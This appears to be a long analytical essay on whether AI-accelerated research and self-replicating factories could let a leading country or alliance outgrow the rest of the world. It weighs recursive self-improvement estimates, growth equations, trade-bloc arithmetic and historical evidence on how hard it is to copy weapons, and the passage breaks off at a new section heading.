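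This difference could hold for a whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce everything else. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer. A leader's software and mathematics might therefore improve quickly while its factories improve at about the same pace as before, so its lead would grow in algorithms but stay steady in output.

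Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also accounts for the delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. Burtsev divides *p* by *q*, rather than subtracting them as above, and calls the result a reproduction number. When it is above one, small advantages grow, as an epidemic does when each patient infects more than one other person. But an advantage cannot multiply by more than the reproduction number during one delay, however much research is done. If the number is 1.5 and the delay is six months, an advantage of 10% needs at least two years to reach about 60%. A leader that wants to go faster has to shorten the delay, which more researchers alone will not do.

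In Burtsev's model, *q* also rises as an approach nears the limit of what it can achieve, so acceleration can be temporary. Davidson and colleagues describe a similar "bumpy" scenario in which better software quickly multiplies effective compute by about a thousand, then the easy gains run out and further progress has to wait for better chips. If the burst took less than three months, the leader could briefly have almost a thousand times as much effective compute as its rival. The rival would go through the same burst three months later, while the leader was progressing slowly.

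Self-copying manufacturing would change the AI race most by speeding up growth in the supply of computing. In one of Burtsev's examples, moving from human-level to far superhuman AI takes a hundred times more computing, and the supply grows by about 28% a year. At that rate, the increase takes 18 years. Factories that doubled every week would provide it in under seven weeks, if they could make the chips and get enough power.

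### Designing before the tools exist

Engineers can use known science to design some things in detail before they have the tools to build them, then start making them as soon as the tools arrive. Drexler called this design-ahead in *Engines of Creation*. The 7,694-atom transistor and Phoenix's tabletop nanofactory are both examples. Both designs are public, so a lagging power can start with the same drawings as the leader.

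Suppose the leader gets its first factory in month 0 and the laggard in month 3. Each needs six months to design a much faster second factory and two months to debug it. If either side finishes that design before its first factory arrives, it needs only the two months of debugging afterward.

| Who designs ahead | Leader's fast factory | Laggard's fast factory |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Month 8 | Month 11 |
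| Only the leader | Month 2 | Month 11 |
| Only the laggard | Month 8 | Month 5 |
| Both | Month 2 | Month 5 |

A laggard that designs ahead while the leader does not can turn a three-month delay into a three-month lead. If both design ahead, the lead stays at three months, but the gap is worse for the laggard because more progress fits into those months. The leader now has its fast factory before the laggard has any factory. The laggard still has to design ahead, because its worst case in the table is when only the leader does. This work needs engineers and computers but no factory.

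A design made in advance can fail if its designers guess wrong about the tool that will build it. In Ottawa, Blue and colleagues learned only by experiment that they needed to redesign their first molecule. A state that has the tools learns such facts months before a state that has only calculations. The laggard can hedge by preparing designs for several kinds of tool, or designs that tolerate more errors than it expects.

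The leader's new computers also make the laggard's stockpiled designs less valuable. If the first factory gave the leader a thousand times more computing for design, the leader could do as much computing in three months as the laggard could do in 250 years at its old rate. The laggard's designs could therefore be enough for the first generation of products, but they would probably be out of date by the second or third.

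AI research has its own form of design-ahead. Recent improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an AI system's capability equals its computing power multiplied by the smaller of its computing power and the quality of its algorithms. If the leader and the laggard both have algorithms of quality 10, but the leader has 10 units of computing power and the laggard has 2, the leader's capability is 100 and the laggard's is 4. The laggard can't yet benefit from most of its algorithms' quality, but it catches up as soon as it obtains eight more units of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers haven't developed algorithms for computers far larger than today's because they have had no incentive to. A state that is short of chips now but expects to have them later has that incentive.

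### How strong the loop is today

AI companies are the only place where anyone can currently measure this loop, and their measures are hard to compare. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company also estimated how much of the whole research process Claude directs. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) gives the estimate for August 2026, when people still supervised the work. Anthropic's own post on the measurement put the share for February below 1%. Anthropic's models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the rise is more informative than the exact level.

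Neither number measures the speed of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes a risk report from the same August, in which Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, then examined the company using internal data and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, so AI alone accounts for a factor of 1.7 or 1.8, which agrees with the risk report.

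The gap between the share of code and the overall speedup shows how much the slow steps matter. If writing code took a company no time and it still worked only 1.8 times as fast, the rest of the process must have taken 56% of the original time. METR found that AI was mostly helping researchers and could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

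In October 2026, Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and investment in its organisation. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that a few weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He was using the term in the broad sense of AI helping to develop its successors. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while the later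 remark came in an interview. Both could be true, however, since AI could be a major factor in progress without making progress accelerate.

Faster progress does not prove that the loop is responsible. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many tests, and finds that the score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. AI was doing little of the research at that time. The speedup coincided with models trained to reason at length and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts.

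Cunningham and colleagues use the same index to estimate whether the loop could keep accelerating without additional staff or computing from outside. Raising a model's score by one point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. By their estimate, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have grown at about the same pace, each tripling in a year. To sustain the acceleration, each point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That is 9% a point, below the 15% needed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated. If doubling research effort doubles the pace of discovery, 9% corresponds to a *b* of about −0.4. AI progress has not slowed as a negative *b* would suggest, because the companies keep adding chips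 and people.

But the average may hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Burtsev warns that crossing the threshold would be hard to notice, because growth just above it looks much like growth just below it.

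Burtsev also finds that rivals can cross the threshold together when none could alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8, so that their own improvements die away, but each also gains 0.3 from the other's work. Together they have a number of 1.1, and improvements grow. In Burtsev's simulations, three groups that share freely get from human-level to far superhuman AI in 2.8 years, while three that keep mostly to themselves take 6.1 years, despite putting in more effort. These numbers follow from values Burtsev chose for illustration. But if AI research today is close to the threshold, a leader that shuts its rivals out to protect its lead could also slow itself down.

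## Whether size and trade can outweigh a head start

States A and B have so far had similar land, energy and engineers, so A's only advantage was its three-month head start. Real rivals differ in size. At market exchange rates, the United States produces about a quarter of world output and China about a fifth, while every other country produces less than a twentieth. A large laggard might make up for a late start by investing more in factories and research. A large country might even pull away from a smaller rival without a head start.

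### Why a larger economy might grow faster

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's article on outgrowing the world, states its growth equation in terms of a country's starting output:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

Here *Y*<sub>0</sub> is output at the start, *t* is the time since then, and *k* is a constant that all countries share. The percentage growth rate equals *k* times current output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate.

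Suppose A produces 60% of world output and B 40%, and they neither trade nor share ideas. If A starts out growing at 3% a year, B grows at 2%.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months later A's share passes 99%. By then A's output doubles in a month, while B's is growing at 6% a year.

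B is on the same curve as A, but it needs almost 17 years to grow from 40 to 60, where A began. Size therefore works like a head start, and how much it matters depends on how fast both eventually grow. Forethought similarly estimates that at today's growth rates, a country 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both later double in size every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, which would make the larger country 128 times the size of its rival.

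That estimate assumes growth speeds up gradually from today's slow rate. If AI first lifted A's growth to 30% a year, B would need only 20 months to get from 40 to 60. The next table shows how much this matters if growth is capped at one doubling a year.

| Shares of A and B | Lead and final gap if A starts at 3% growth | Lead and final gap if A starts at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% and 49.5% | 8 months, 1.6 to 1 | 25 days, 1.05 to 1 |
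| 55% and 45% | 7 years, 170 to 1 | 9 months, 1.7 to 1 |
| 60% and 40% | 17 years, 100,000 to 1 | 20 months, 3.2 to 1 |

A sudden jump in growth is better for the smaller country than a gradual rise to the same rate, as long as both countries jump at the same time.

The equation's weak point is its assumption that size itself speeds up growth. China and India have grown faster than the United States for decades. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also finds that other rich countries of very different sizes have maximum growth rates comparable to that of the United States. A factory can copy itself as fast in a small country as in a large one. A large economy does have an advantage in research, because a better design costs the same to develop whether ten factories use it or ten thousand. But that advantage disappears if the small country can use the same designs.

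For the same reason, greater output does not always mean better technology. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead. That could be true if the extra output came from better machines. But the United States produces eight times as much as Britain mostly because it has five times as many people. Eight times the output is three doublings, which would imply a 90-year lead, and American technology is nowhere near that far ahead of Britain's.

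### Why the leader needs more than half

Davidson's first objection to the argument is that the equation should apply to trading blocs, because countries that trade grow partly on each other's output. Suppose the United States, with 25% of world output, stops trading, while the other countries, with 75%, keep trading as a bloc. If the bloc's growth rate starts at 3% a year, the United States' starts at 1%. After 30 years, the bloc's output has risen tenfold and the United States' by 43%, leaving the United States with less than 5% of the total.

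The United States might instead try to pass half of world output by negotiating favourable terms of trade with the bloc's members. Forethought doubts this would work, because a country that would become insignificant without trade cannot demand much. Davidson replies that a country could still outgrow the world if it had more than half of world output before it cut itself off.

He thinks AI could take the United States past that mark. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output also rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the American share would go from 25% to 73%. The same rise would take China's share to two thirds.

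The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the starting date. Britain had about 3% of world output in 1700, before the industrial revolution, and 5% in 1820. Its share peaked at about 9% around 1870. From 1700 to the peak, British output rose a little more than threefold relative to the rest of the world's. An equal rise would take the United States to 53% of world output, but a rise equal to Britain's from 1820 would take it to only 38%. The early figures are also uncertain. Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, writes that the economist Angus Maddison's data contain a large amount of "guesstimation" for the years before 1870. The British precedent therefore suggests that the United States might pass half of world output, but only narrowly.

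The other way to exceed half of world output is to form an alliance. Forethought counts about 25% of world output for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia, which makes 50.5%. Losing even Australia would take the bloc below half, so every member could demand large concessions for staying. These shares are also measured at market exchange rates. After adjusting for the lower prices in poorer countries, the American share is about 15% and the whole bloc's is below 40%. The adjusted figures are probably the better guide to how many factories and robots a country could build from its own resources.

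Members of an alliance that outgrew the rest of the world could then use the same method against each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from splitting off. The second reply is stronger, but it doesn't apply to an alliance, which has no such government.

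### What it costs to stop trading

Davidson's second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips require machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and a country that lost access to them would have to repeat decades of work. He supposes, for illustration, that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60% of world output would still have 60%, so it could outgrow the rest.

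If the leader's output falls to one third, it must double about 1.6 times to recover. That would take 48 years if output doubles every 30 years, as it does now, 19 months if it doubles every year, and 11 days if it doubles every week. Davidson argues that dominance would be worth a few weeks of slower growth, but that assumes growth has already become extremely fast. Binder and Forethought expect a fully automated economy to double yearly at first. If the leader was growing at that rate before the fall, recovery would take nearly three years by Davidson's own equation, rather than 19 months, because an economy a third as large also grows a third as fast.

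A gradual break in trade would be easier for the leader to bear, and Davidson considers it more likely. If the leader's output would otherwise double every year, spreading the threefold loss over three years would still leave its output 2.7 times higher at the end. The leader might not have to break off trade at all if threatening to do so persuaded other countries to accept terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

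But the threat works only if the break would not hurt the leader much more than its rivals. If A starts with 60% of the total and shrinks to a third of its size, while the rest start with 40% and shrink to half, each side ends up with 20% of the original total and A loses its advantage in size. A leader that starts with 60% stays ahead only if its rivals keep less than one and a half times the fraction that it keeps. A leader that starts with 51% loses its advantage if it is hit even slightly harder than its rivals.

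An alliance that included the main chip suppliers would therefore be in a much better position than the United States alone. The American government has started to build one, called Pax Silica. According to the White House paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2026), its members range from Japan, which makes chip-making equipment, to Qatar, which invests in data centres. The paper reports that members' economies grew by 2.5% on average between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, against 1.1% for the G7 countries. The partnership can't have caused this difference, because it began in December 2025.

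Even if the leader broke away successfully, it would be poorer for a time than if it had kept trading. Forethought accepts this, but says the leader might eventually end up richer if world output stopped growing and the leader had a larger share of it. Even then, going from 60% to 99% of a fixed total would make a country only 65% richer, which is less than a year's growth if output doubles annually. A government would accept this loss only if it wanted power over its rivals or protection from them. It would also have to keep them from copying its technology, which Davidson considers the strongest objection to his argument.

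### How large a head start a small leader needs

A country with less than half of world output could still pass half by growing before other countries get the technology. A country that starts with 25% would need to triple its output to reach half, which takes 1.6 doublings. The table's figures depend on the rest of the world barely growing until it also gets the technology.

| Leader's share of world output | Doublings to reach half | Head start needed if output doubles yearly | Longest doubling time for which six months is enough |
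|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (United States) | 1.6 | 19 months | 3.8 months |
| 20% (China) | 2 | 2 years | 3 months |
| 3% (Britain) | 5 | 5 years | 5 weeks |
| 0.5% (Israel) | 7.6 | 7.6 years | 24 days |

Overtaking a single rival is easier. If China got the technology first and its output doubled every year, it would pass the United States after four months. Between countries of similar size, a head start of a few months can matter more than the difference in size.

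Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argued in the online discussion of Davidson's article that even Israel might outgrow the world with a six-month lead. He assumed AI progress as fast as in his scenario, and no war or embargo. If research ran 100 times faster than now, six months would bring 50 years of ordinary progress. Israel could sell software, drugs, films and advice to the whole world and spend the income on minerals and machinery. By the time its rivals were converting their first car plants, it would already have advanced factories building advanced robots. He put the chance that superintelligent AI could go from research to working nanobots in under three months at more than 5% but less than half.

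Davidson agreed that the advantage could be enormous. He estimated that in such a scenario a six-month lead might mean a million times more effective compute, comparable to having 1,000 times as many researchers who also think faster and better. But software progress would eventually slow, and then the others would get AI about as good. If building up industry took many more years, they would have time to catch up. He also doubted that the leader could get what it needed from existing companies on its own terms. ASML could wait six months and sell to the laggard instead. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson thought that hacking would fail, because the company keeps its secrets offline and in people's heads, and that rebuilding its factories would take many months, since they contain years of its suppliers' output.

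The figures for robot factories support Davidson. Even if output doubled every four months, the fast end of the range in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Israel's share would rise only from 0.5% to 1.4% in half a year. Selling services would help, but less than Kokotajlo's argument suggests. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If Israel somehow took in a tenth of the world's income for six months and spent it all on equipment, that would come to about $6 trillion, or 1.5% of the total. It would still need more than five doublings.

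A small country would also have little land for solar power. Israel has about 0.015% of the world's land area, enough to supply roughly 0.9 terawatts with the solar design in Binder's series, or a twentieth of the power the world uses now. In Kokotajlo's scenario, fusion reactors or nanobots get around this limit. He also accepted that the leader would have to use its advantage to take territory, because otherwise the rest of the world would eventually catch up. So a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world only with a technology far faster than robot factories, and even then it would need resources from abroad.

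In his first version of the example, Israel had 5% of the world's AI computing and the United States had more than ten times as much. He withdrew that version because he also conceded that the United States could use its greater computing to catch up quickly. Instead, he simply assumed that the United States would need six months to catch up.

Davidson had made a similar calculation for a single company. If it acquired $1 trillion of equipment and had nine months before anyone matched its AI, its equipment would have to double every month to exceed the rest of the world's $400 trillion. He first bet against this because he expected equipment to take about a year to double. He also thought that a rival with more equipment would soon have better technology, since its next doubling would mean building more machines than the leader had ever built, and it would learn from making them. After the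 discussion he still bet against the company, but he thought its chances were better than he had supposed because much smarter AI might learn more from each machine.

### The White House's second Great Divergence

Like Davidson, the Council of Economic Advisers argues from the history of the Great Divergence, the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The Council asks whether AI will cause a second divergence. It finds that the United States leads on most measures of AI, with China second and the European Union third, and it presents the Trump administration's policies as a way to keep that lead.

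The growth estimates it collects are far too small to produce a divergence like the first. They range from about 1%, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 45%, in a Bank for International Settlements working paper, and most are for the total gain in output after ten years. If the United States gained the full 45% and every other country gained nothing, its share of world output would rise from 25% to 33%. It would rise to 26% with Goldman Sachs's estimate of 7%.

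A different kind of estimate in the list comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who calculated in 2001 that output could grow by 45% a year if machines did all human work. If only the United States had the technology and grew at that rate, it would produce more than half of world output in about three years. The Council says that such AI is generally outside the paper's scope, so the paper raises the possibility of a second Great Divergence but leaves out the kind of AI most likely to produce one.

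The Council's comparison of countries shows that a large advantage in size has so far given only a small lead. American companies received $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion in China, although the Chinese government spent an estimated $56 billion in 2025. The United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing in May 2025, according to data that cover only 10% to 20% of the total. Yet a Microsoft report quoted by the Council found that seven countries had models among the best 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the United States in late 2025. To test Kokotajlo's argument, Israel would have to turn that deficit into a six-month lead.

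### If growth hardly speeds up

Most economists expect growth far below Hanson's 45%. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI professionals, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, says it included 69 leading economists and ended in February 2026. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual growth for the American economy.

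On average, the economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work and robots can help in any home or factory, they forecast growth of 3.5%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. News of better AI models is therefore unlikely to settle the dispute.

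At 3.5% annual growth, neither a head start nor a large economy would let a country quickly overtake the rest of the world combined. A six-month head start would be worth less than 2% of output. If the United States grew at that rate and the rest of the world at 2.5%, the American share of world output would take more than a century to rise from a quarter to half.

The economists' reasons include slow adoption, infrastructure shortages, ageing populations and the record of earlier technologies. But Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI arrives that can broadly replace human labour.

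Part of the disagreement is about whether some work will always need people, but that need alone would not protect a lagging country. If every product still needed 5% of the human labour it needs today, the same workforce could make 20 times as much once it had enough machines. If the United States got there first, it would have 87% of world output. Slow adoption would protect a lagging country more, because it delays the leader as well. If American firms took ten years to put the new machines to use, a rival that started six months later and moved at the same pace would trail by only 5% of the adoption process.

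## How a laggard learns from the leader

A state that starts late has less to find out for itself. By the time B builds its first factory, A has shown that such a factory works, has probably sold some of its products, and employs people who know how to make more. B can use this knowledge to shorten A's lead, but it still has to build the factories that A already has. How much the lead shrinks depends on how much of A's knowledge B gets, and how soon.

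### The price of being early

Some rivals would develop the technology soon after the leader without copying anything, because waiting makes it much cheaper to develop, as Gubrud argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Advances in chemistry, electronics and biotechnology around the world complete part of the work each year, whether or not anyone is racing. He expected a race to begin once the goal seemed about five years' effort away, with the United States, Japan and Europe leading and countries such as Russia, China, India and Israel joining.

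Gubrud gave no cost curve, but a simple one shows how his argument works. If the project's cost halves every year, a country with a tenth of the leader's budget can afford it 3.3 years after the leader. If the cost falls tenfold every year, the wait is only one year. A faster fall in cost therefore shortens the leader's head start. But if factories doubled in number every month, a country that started even one year late would have 1/4,096 as many as the leader.

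Gubrud's argument also assumes that every country faces the same falling cost. A state with AI that could do research might finish five years of work in a few months, while the cost to everyone else hardly changed. The argument therefore seems strongest for the years before the breakthrough, when most of the science is public, and weaker once the leader's own tools drive progress.

### What the laggard can learn, and from what

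The simplest thing B can learn is that the technology works. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), a study of why states struggle to copy weapons, recounts that Kelly Johnson, one of the great American aircraft designers, thought the oddly shaped stealth aircraft that became the F-117 would never fly. Once it flew, rivals knew that such an aircraft was possible. But knowing this did not give them the software that constantly adjusted the aircraft's controls, without which it could not fly. That software came from more than twenty years of work by dozens of people.

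An announcement can also show rivals which research direction to pursue. Forethought gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published a graph showing how o1's performance varied with the computing power it used while answering. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

Publications can pass on anything that people know how to write down. In the 1910s, Ford let the press print any of its methods, and mass production spread to other industries. This worked because the assembly line had already broken the job into steps simple enough to describe. Publications leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain from experience but can't put into words. An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing may see that one version of a part will be easier to make than another, but be unable to explain why.

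A sample of a product often doesn't show a laggard how to make it. Before 1914, a sample was still often enough for an industrial country to make its own version. Japan bought British warships, analysed and tested them, and by 1913 had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Fighter aircraft proved much harder to copy. In 2004, China broke off a licensing agreement for the Russian Su-27 and began to make its own version. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with every 400 hours for the Su-27's. In 2016, China bought 24 aircraft of a newer Russian model derived from the Su-27.

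A captured nanofactory would help B more than a captured fighter because it could make copies of itself, whereas B would need a factory to build more fighters. If B obtained one working nanofactory, with its design files and suitable feedstock, it could start copying immediately without understanding how the machine worked. A might try to prevent this by building in a lock. Robot factories would be safer from theft because copying them takes a whole industry of mines, chip plants and machine tools, so a stolen robot would be about as useful to B as a stolen fighter.

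People hired from the leader can bring some of the tacit knowledge, and they pass it on best face to face. But no one person has enough of it. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 worked on a later stealth fighter, the F-35. Even the country that developed a technology can lose the knowledge when its experts leave. When the United States needed more of a secret material called Fogbank to refurbish its nuclear warheads, it had few records of how it had made the material in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

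Spies and hackers can steal more documents than a defector could carry, but a laggard may still be unable to build what the documents describe. Between 2007 and 2011, Chinese hackers gained access to about fifty terabytes of data on Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli says that stolen designs may be out of date, lack necessary details, or not show how to make the parts work together. A missing detail can be as small as the amount of chloroform in the water used to rinse a new weld. The laggard may also lack the right tools. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to cut them.

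B can also buy what A's factories make, or rent A's AI. B benefits immediately, but A can cut off the supply, and B usually learns little about how to make a product by using it. AI is a partial exception, because customers can train their own models on its answers.

### A model of catching up

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) expresses this kind of learning as an equation. Its evidence was that American farmers with more education adopted profitable new methods earlier, because they could follow the technical literature and tell promising ideas from bad ones. Less educated farmers sensibly waited until the methods had worked for their friends.

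Let *F* be the frontier, the level of technology a country would have if it used everything already known. Let *B* be the level it actually uses. Nelson and Phelps assumed that each year the country closes a fixed share *p* of the difference:

d*B*/d*t* = *p*(*F* − *B*)

More education means a higher *p*. Suppose the frontier grows at a steady rate *g*. If the country grows faster than that, the difference shrinks relative to its own level, so it has less to copy and slows down. If it grows more slowly, it has more to copy and speeds up. It therefore ends up growing at the same rate as the frontier, when *p*(*F* − *B*)/*B* = *g*. Rearranging this gives the gap:

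*F*/*B* = 1 + *g*/*p*

The lead is the time the frontier takes to grow by that factor, which is ln(1 + *g*/*p*)/*g*. If A's technology is the frontier and B closes 5% of the difference each year, the results are:

| Growth of A's technology | Gap | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.4 | 17 years |
| 10% a year | 3 | 11 years |
| 100% a year | 21 | 3 years |

These rates compound continuously, so 100% a year means doubling about every eight months. Faster progress shortens A's lead in years but widens the gap in technology level. In the last row, B is only three years behind, but A's technology is 21 times as advanced. If A's growth suddenly rose from 2% to 100% a year, its technology would go from 1.4 times as advanced as B's to 3.6 times within a year and 13 times within three.

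Nelson and Phelps also considered a simpler model, in which a country always uses the technology of a fixed number of years ago, so faster progress doesn't shorten the lead. If B always trailed by 17 years and A's technology grew at a continuous rate of 100% a year, A's technology would be more than 20 million times B's, instead of 21 times. They thought a fixed delay was unreasonable, because people should adopt new techniques sooner when the reward is larger.

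However, their preferred equation may overstate how much a country that is far behind can copy. In the last row of the table, B's technology also grows by 100% a year, entirely through copying. B might not be able to absorb that much. Suppose copying could never add more than 5% a year to B's technology, and added less as B approached the frontier, so that d*B*/d*t* = *pB*(1 − *B*/*F*). If A's technology grew by 2% a year, B would settle at a gap of 1.7. If A's technology grew by more than 5% a year, B would fall further and further behind.

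Nelson and Phelps called their models "excessively simple", and the models assume that anyone can use the frontier knowledge. If A keeps its knowledge secret, *p* is lower. Their equation is still useful because it implies that the gap stays below two only if *p* is greater than *g*. If A's technology doubled every week, B would have to close half the remaining difference every week to keep the gap at two. Traditional ways of learning from a leader are much too slow for that.

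### The ability to absorb technology

The speed of catching up has varied greatly between countries and periods. In *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, Abramovitz (1986) examined a century of productivity in now-industrialised countries. Those that started behind tended to grow faster, but the convergence was strong only in the 25 years after the Second World War. Abramovitz writes that the most prominent explanation for that period is that Western countries had a large backlog of unused technology.

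A country needs more than a backlog of unadopted technology to catch up, or the poorest countries would grow fastest. Abramovitz argued that it also needs social capability, which includes education, experienced managers and engineers, and institutions that can finance and run large businesses. Countries should catch up fastest when they are behind in technology but not in social capability. He acknowledged that nobody knew everything the term should cover or how to measure much of it. This makes the idea hard to test, since any failure to catch up could be attributed afterward to low social capability.

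Gilli and Gilli use a narrower idea, absorptive capacity, for what a country needs to copy a particular technology. It includes laboratories, test sites, machine tools, skilled workers and their experience from earlier projects. They argue that advanced weapons now need far more of this capacity than they used to, and that civilian industry supplies less of it. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce started making aircraft engines and was delivering a reliable one within a year. By the 1980s, Japan was a leader in high technology and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16 on which it was based, and cost at least twice as much.

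### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test their theory by comparing Germany before the First World War with China a century later. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had been designing and building advanced warships for little more than a decade. Its navy had known of the idea since 1903 but kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905. Even so, Germany matched the British ship within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, British gunners hit with 2.45% of their shots and German gunners with 2.3%.

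China had much more help in copying the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. It had the hacked files, an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia, technical help from Russia and Israel, and joint ventures with Western aerospace companies. It also spent about $22 billion developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. China's stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, but Gilli and Gilli judge it still inferior to the F-22. Radar could detect it more easily from the sides and rear, and its engines were too weak to sustain supersonic flight efficiently. The engine China had intended for it exploded in a ground test in 2015, and as of 2018 engineers reportedly did not know why.

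This is good evidence that stealth fighters are hard to copy, but weaker evidence that copying hardly helped. Both aircraft took about twenty years to develop, which Gilli and Gilli take to mean that China saved little time. But when China started, its only experience of building combat aircraft was with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. The fact that it still took no longer than the United States suggests that copying helped a lot. Gilli and Gilli also say that China saved just 14% to 20% on cost, based on estimates of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20 and $143 million for each F-22. Those estimates imply a saving of 16% to 30%. They are also costs per aircraft, which normally exclude most of the development work that copying could save.

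Stronger evidence of how much copying costs comes from a US Air Force study of restarting F-22 production, six years after it ended. The restart alone would have cost $10 billion, a quarter of the procurement cost of 194 aircraft, even though the United States already owned the designs and had built the aircraft before.

The most common objection Gilli and Gilli heard was that a state with enough political will can find a way. They told Gady that engineers and managers largely agreed with them, and that the objection came mainly from political scientists. Robert Farley, an expert on military technology, objected in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that governments restrict technology exports because technical difficulty alone doesn't stop weapons technology from spreading. He also thought Gilli and Gilli paid too little attention to the arms trade, since even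 great powers sell each other weapons. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli responded to another of his points, that China trailed the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else.

*Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by the American research organisation MITRE, credits the absorption of foreign technology with most of China's current military capabilities. It quotes a 2021 Pentagon report that put China "at, or near, the frontier of numerous advanced technologies", but also lists the difficulty of copying advanced technologies as a limit on this strategy. These two views are easier to reconcile if a country can close most of the gap quickly but the last part only slowly. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate that the final 10% of perfection takes 40% of the money on most projects. Progress also slows near the frontier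 in the Nelson-Phelps equation, because a country that closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each year gains less as the gap shrinks.

A copy doesn't always have to match the original. USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, said that most Chinese weapons were not as good as the best Western ones but were good enough for many buyers, and much cheaper. A slightly worse self-copying factory would be a bigger handicap. If the leader's factories doubled in number every week and the laggard's took 20% longer, the leader's advantage would double every six weeks until something limited the leader's growth. The laggard would have to use its first factories to build better ones quickly.

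Gilli and Gilli limit their claim to current production methods. Andrea Gilli told Gady that 3D printing might make some parts easier to copy, because the technical details are in a file and the machines are standard. He didn't think this changed much, since printers can't make complete engines or radars, or the most difficult parts. A nanofactory could remove that limit for the products it could make. B would still find its first nanofactory very hard to build, but after that it might need only a stolen file to make whatever A had designed. The findings about fighters apply more directly to robot factories, which would still need thousands of specialised parts.

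### When AI does the leader's work

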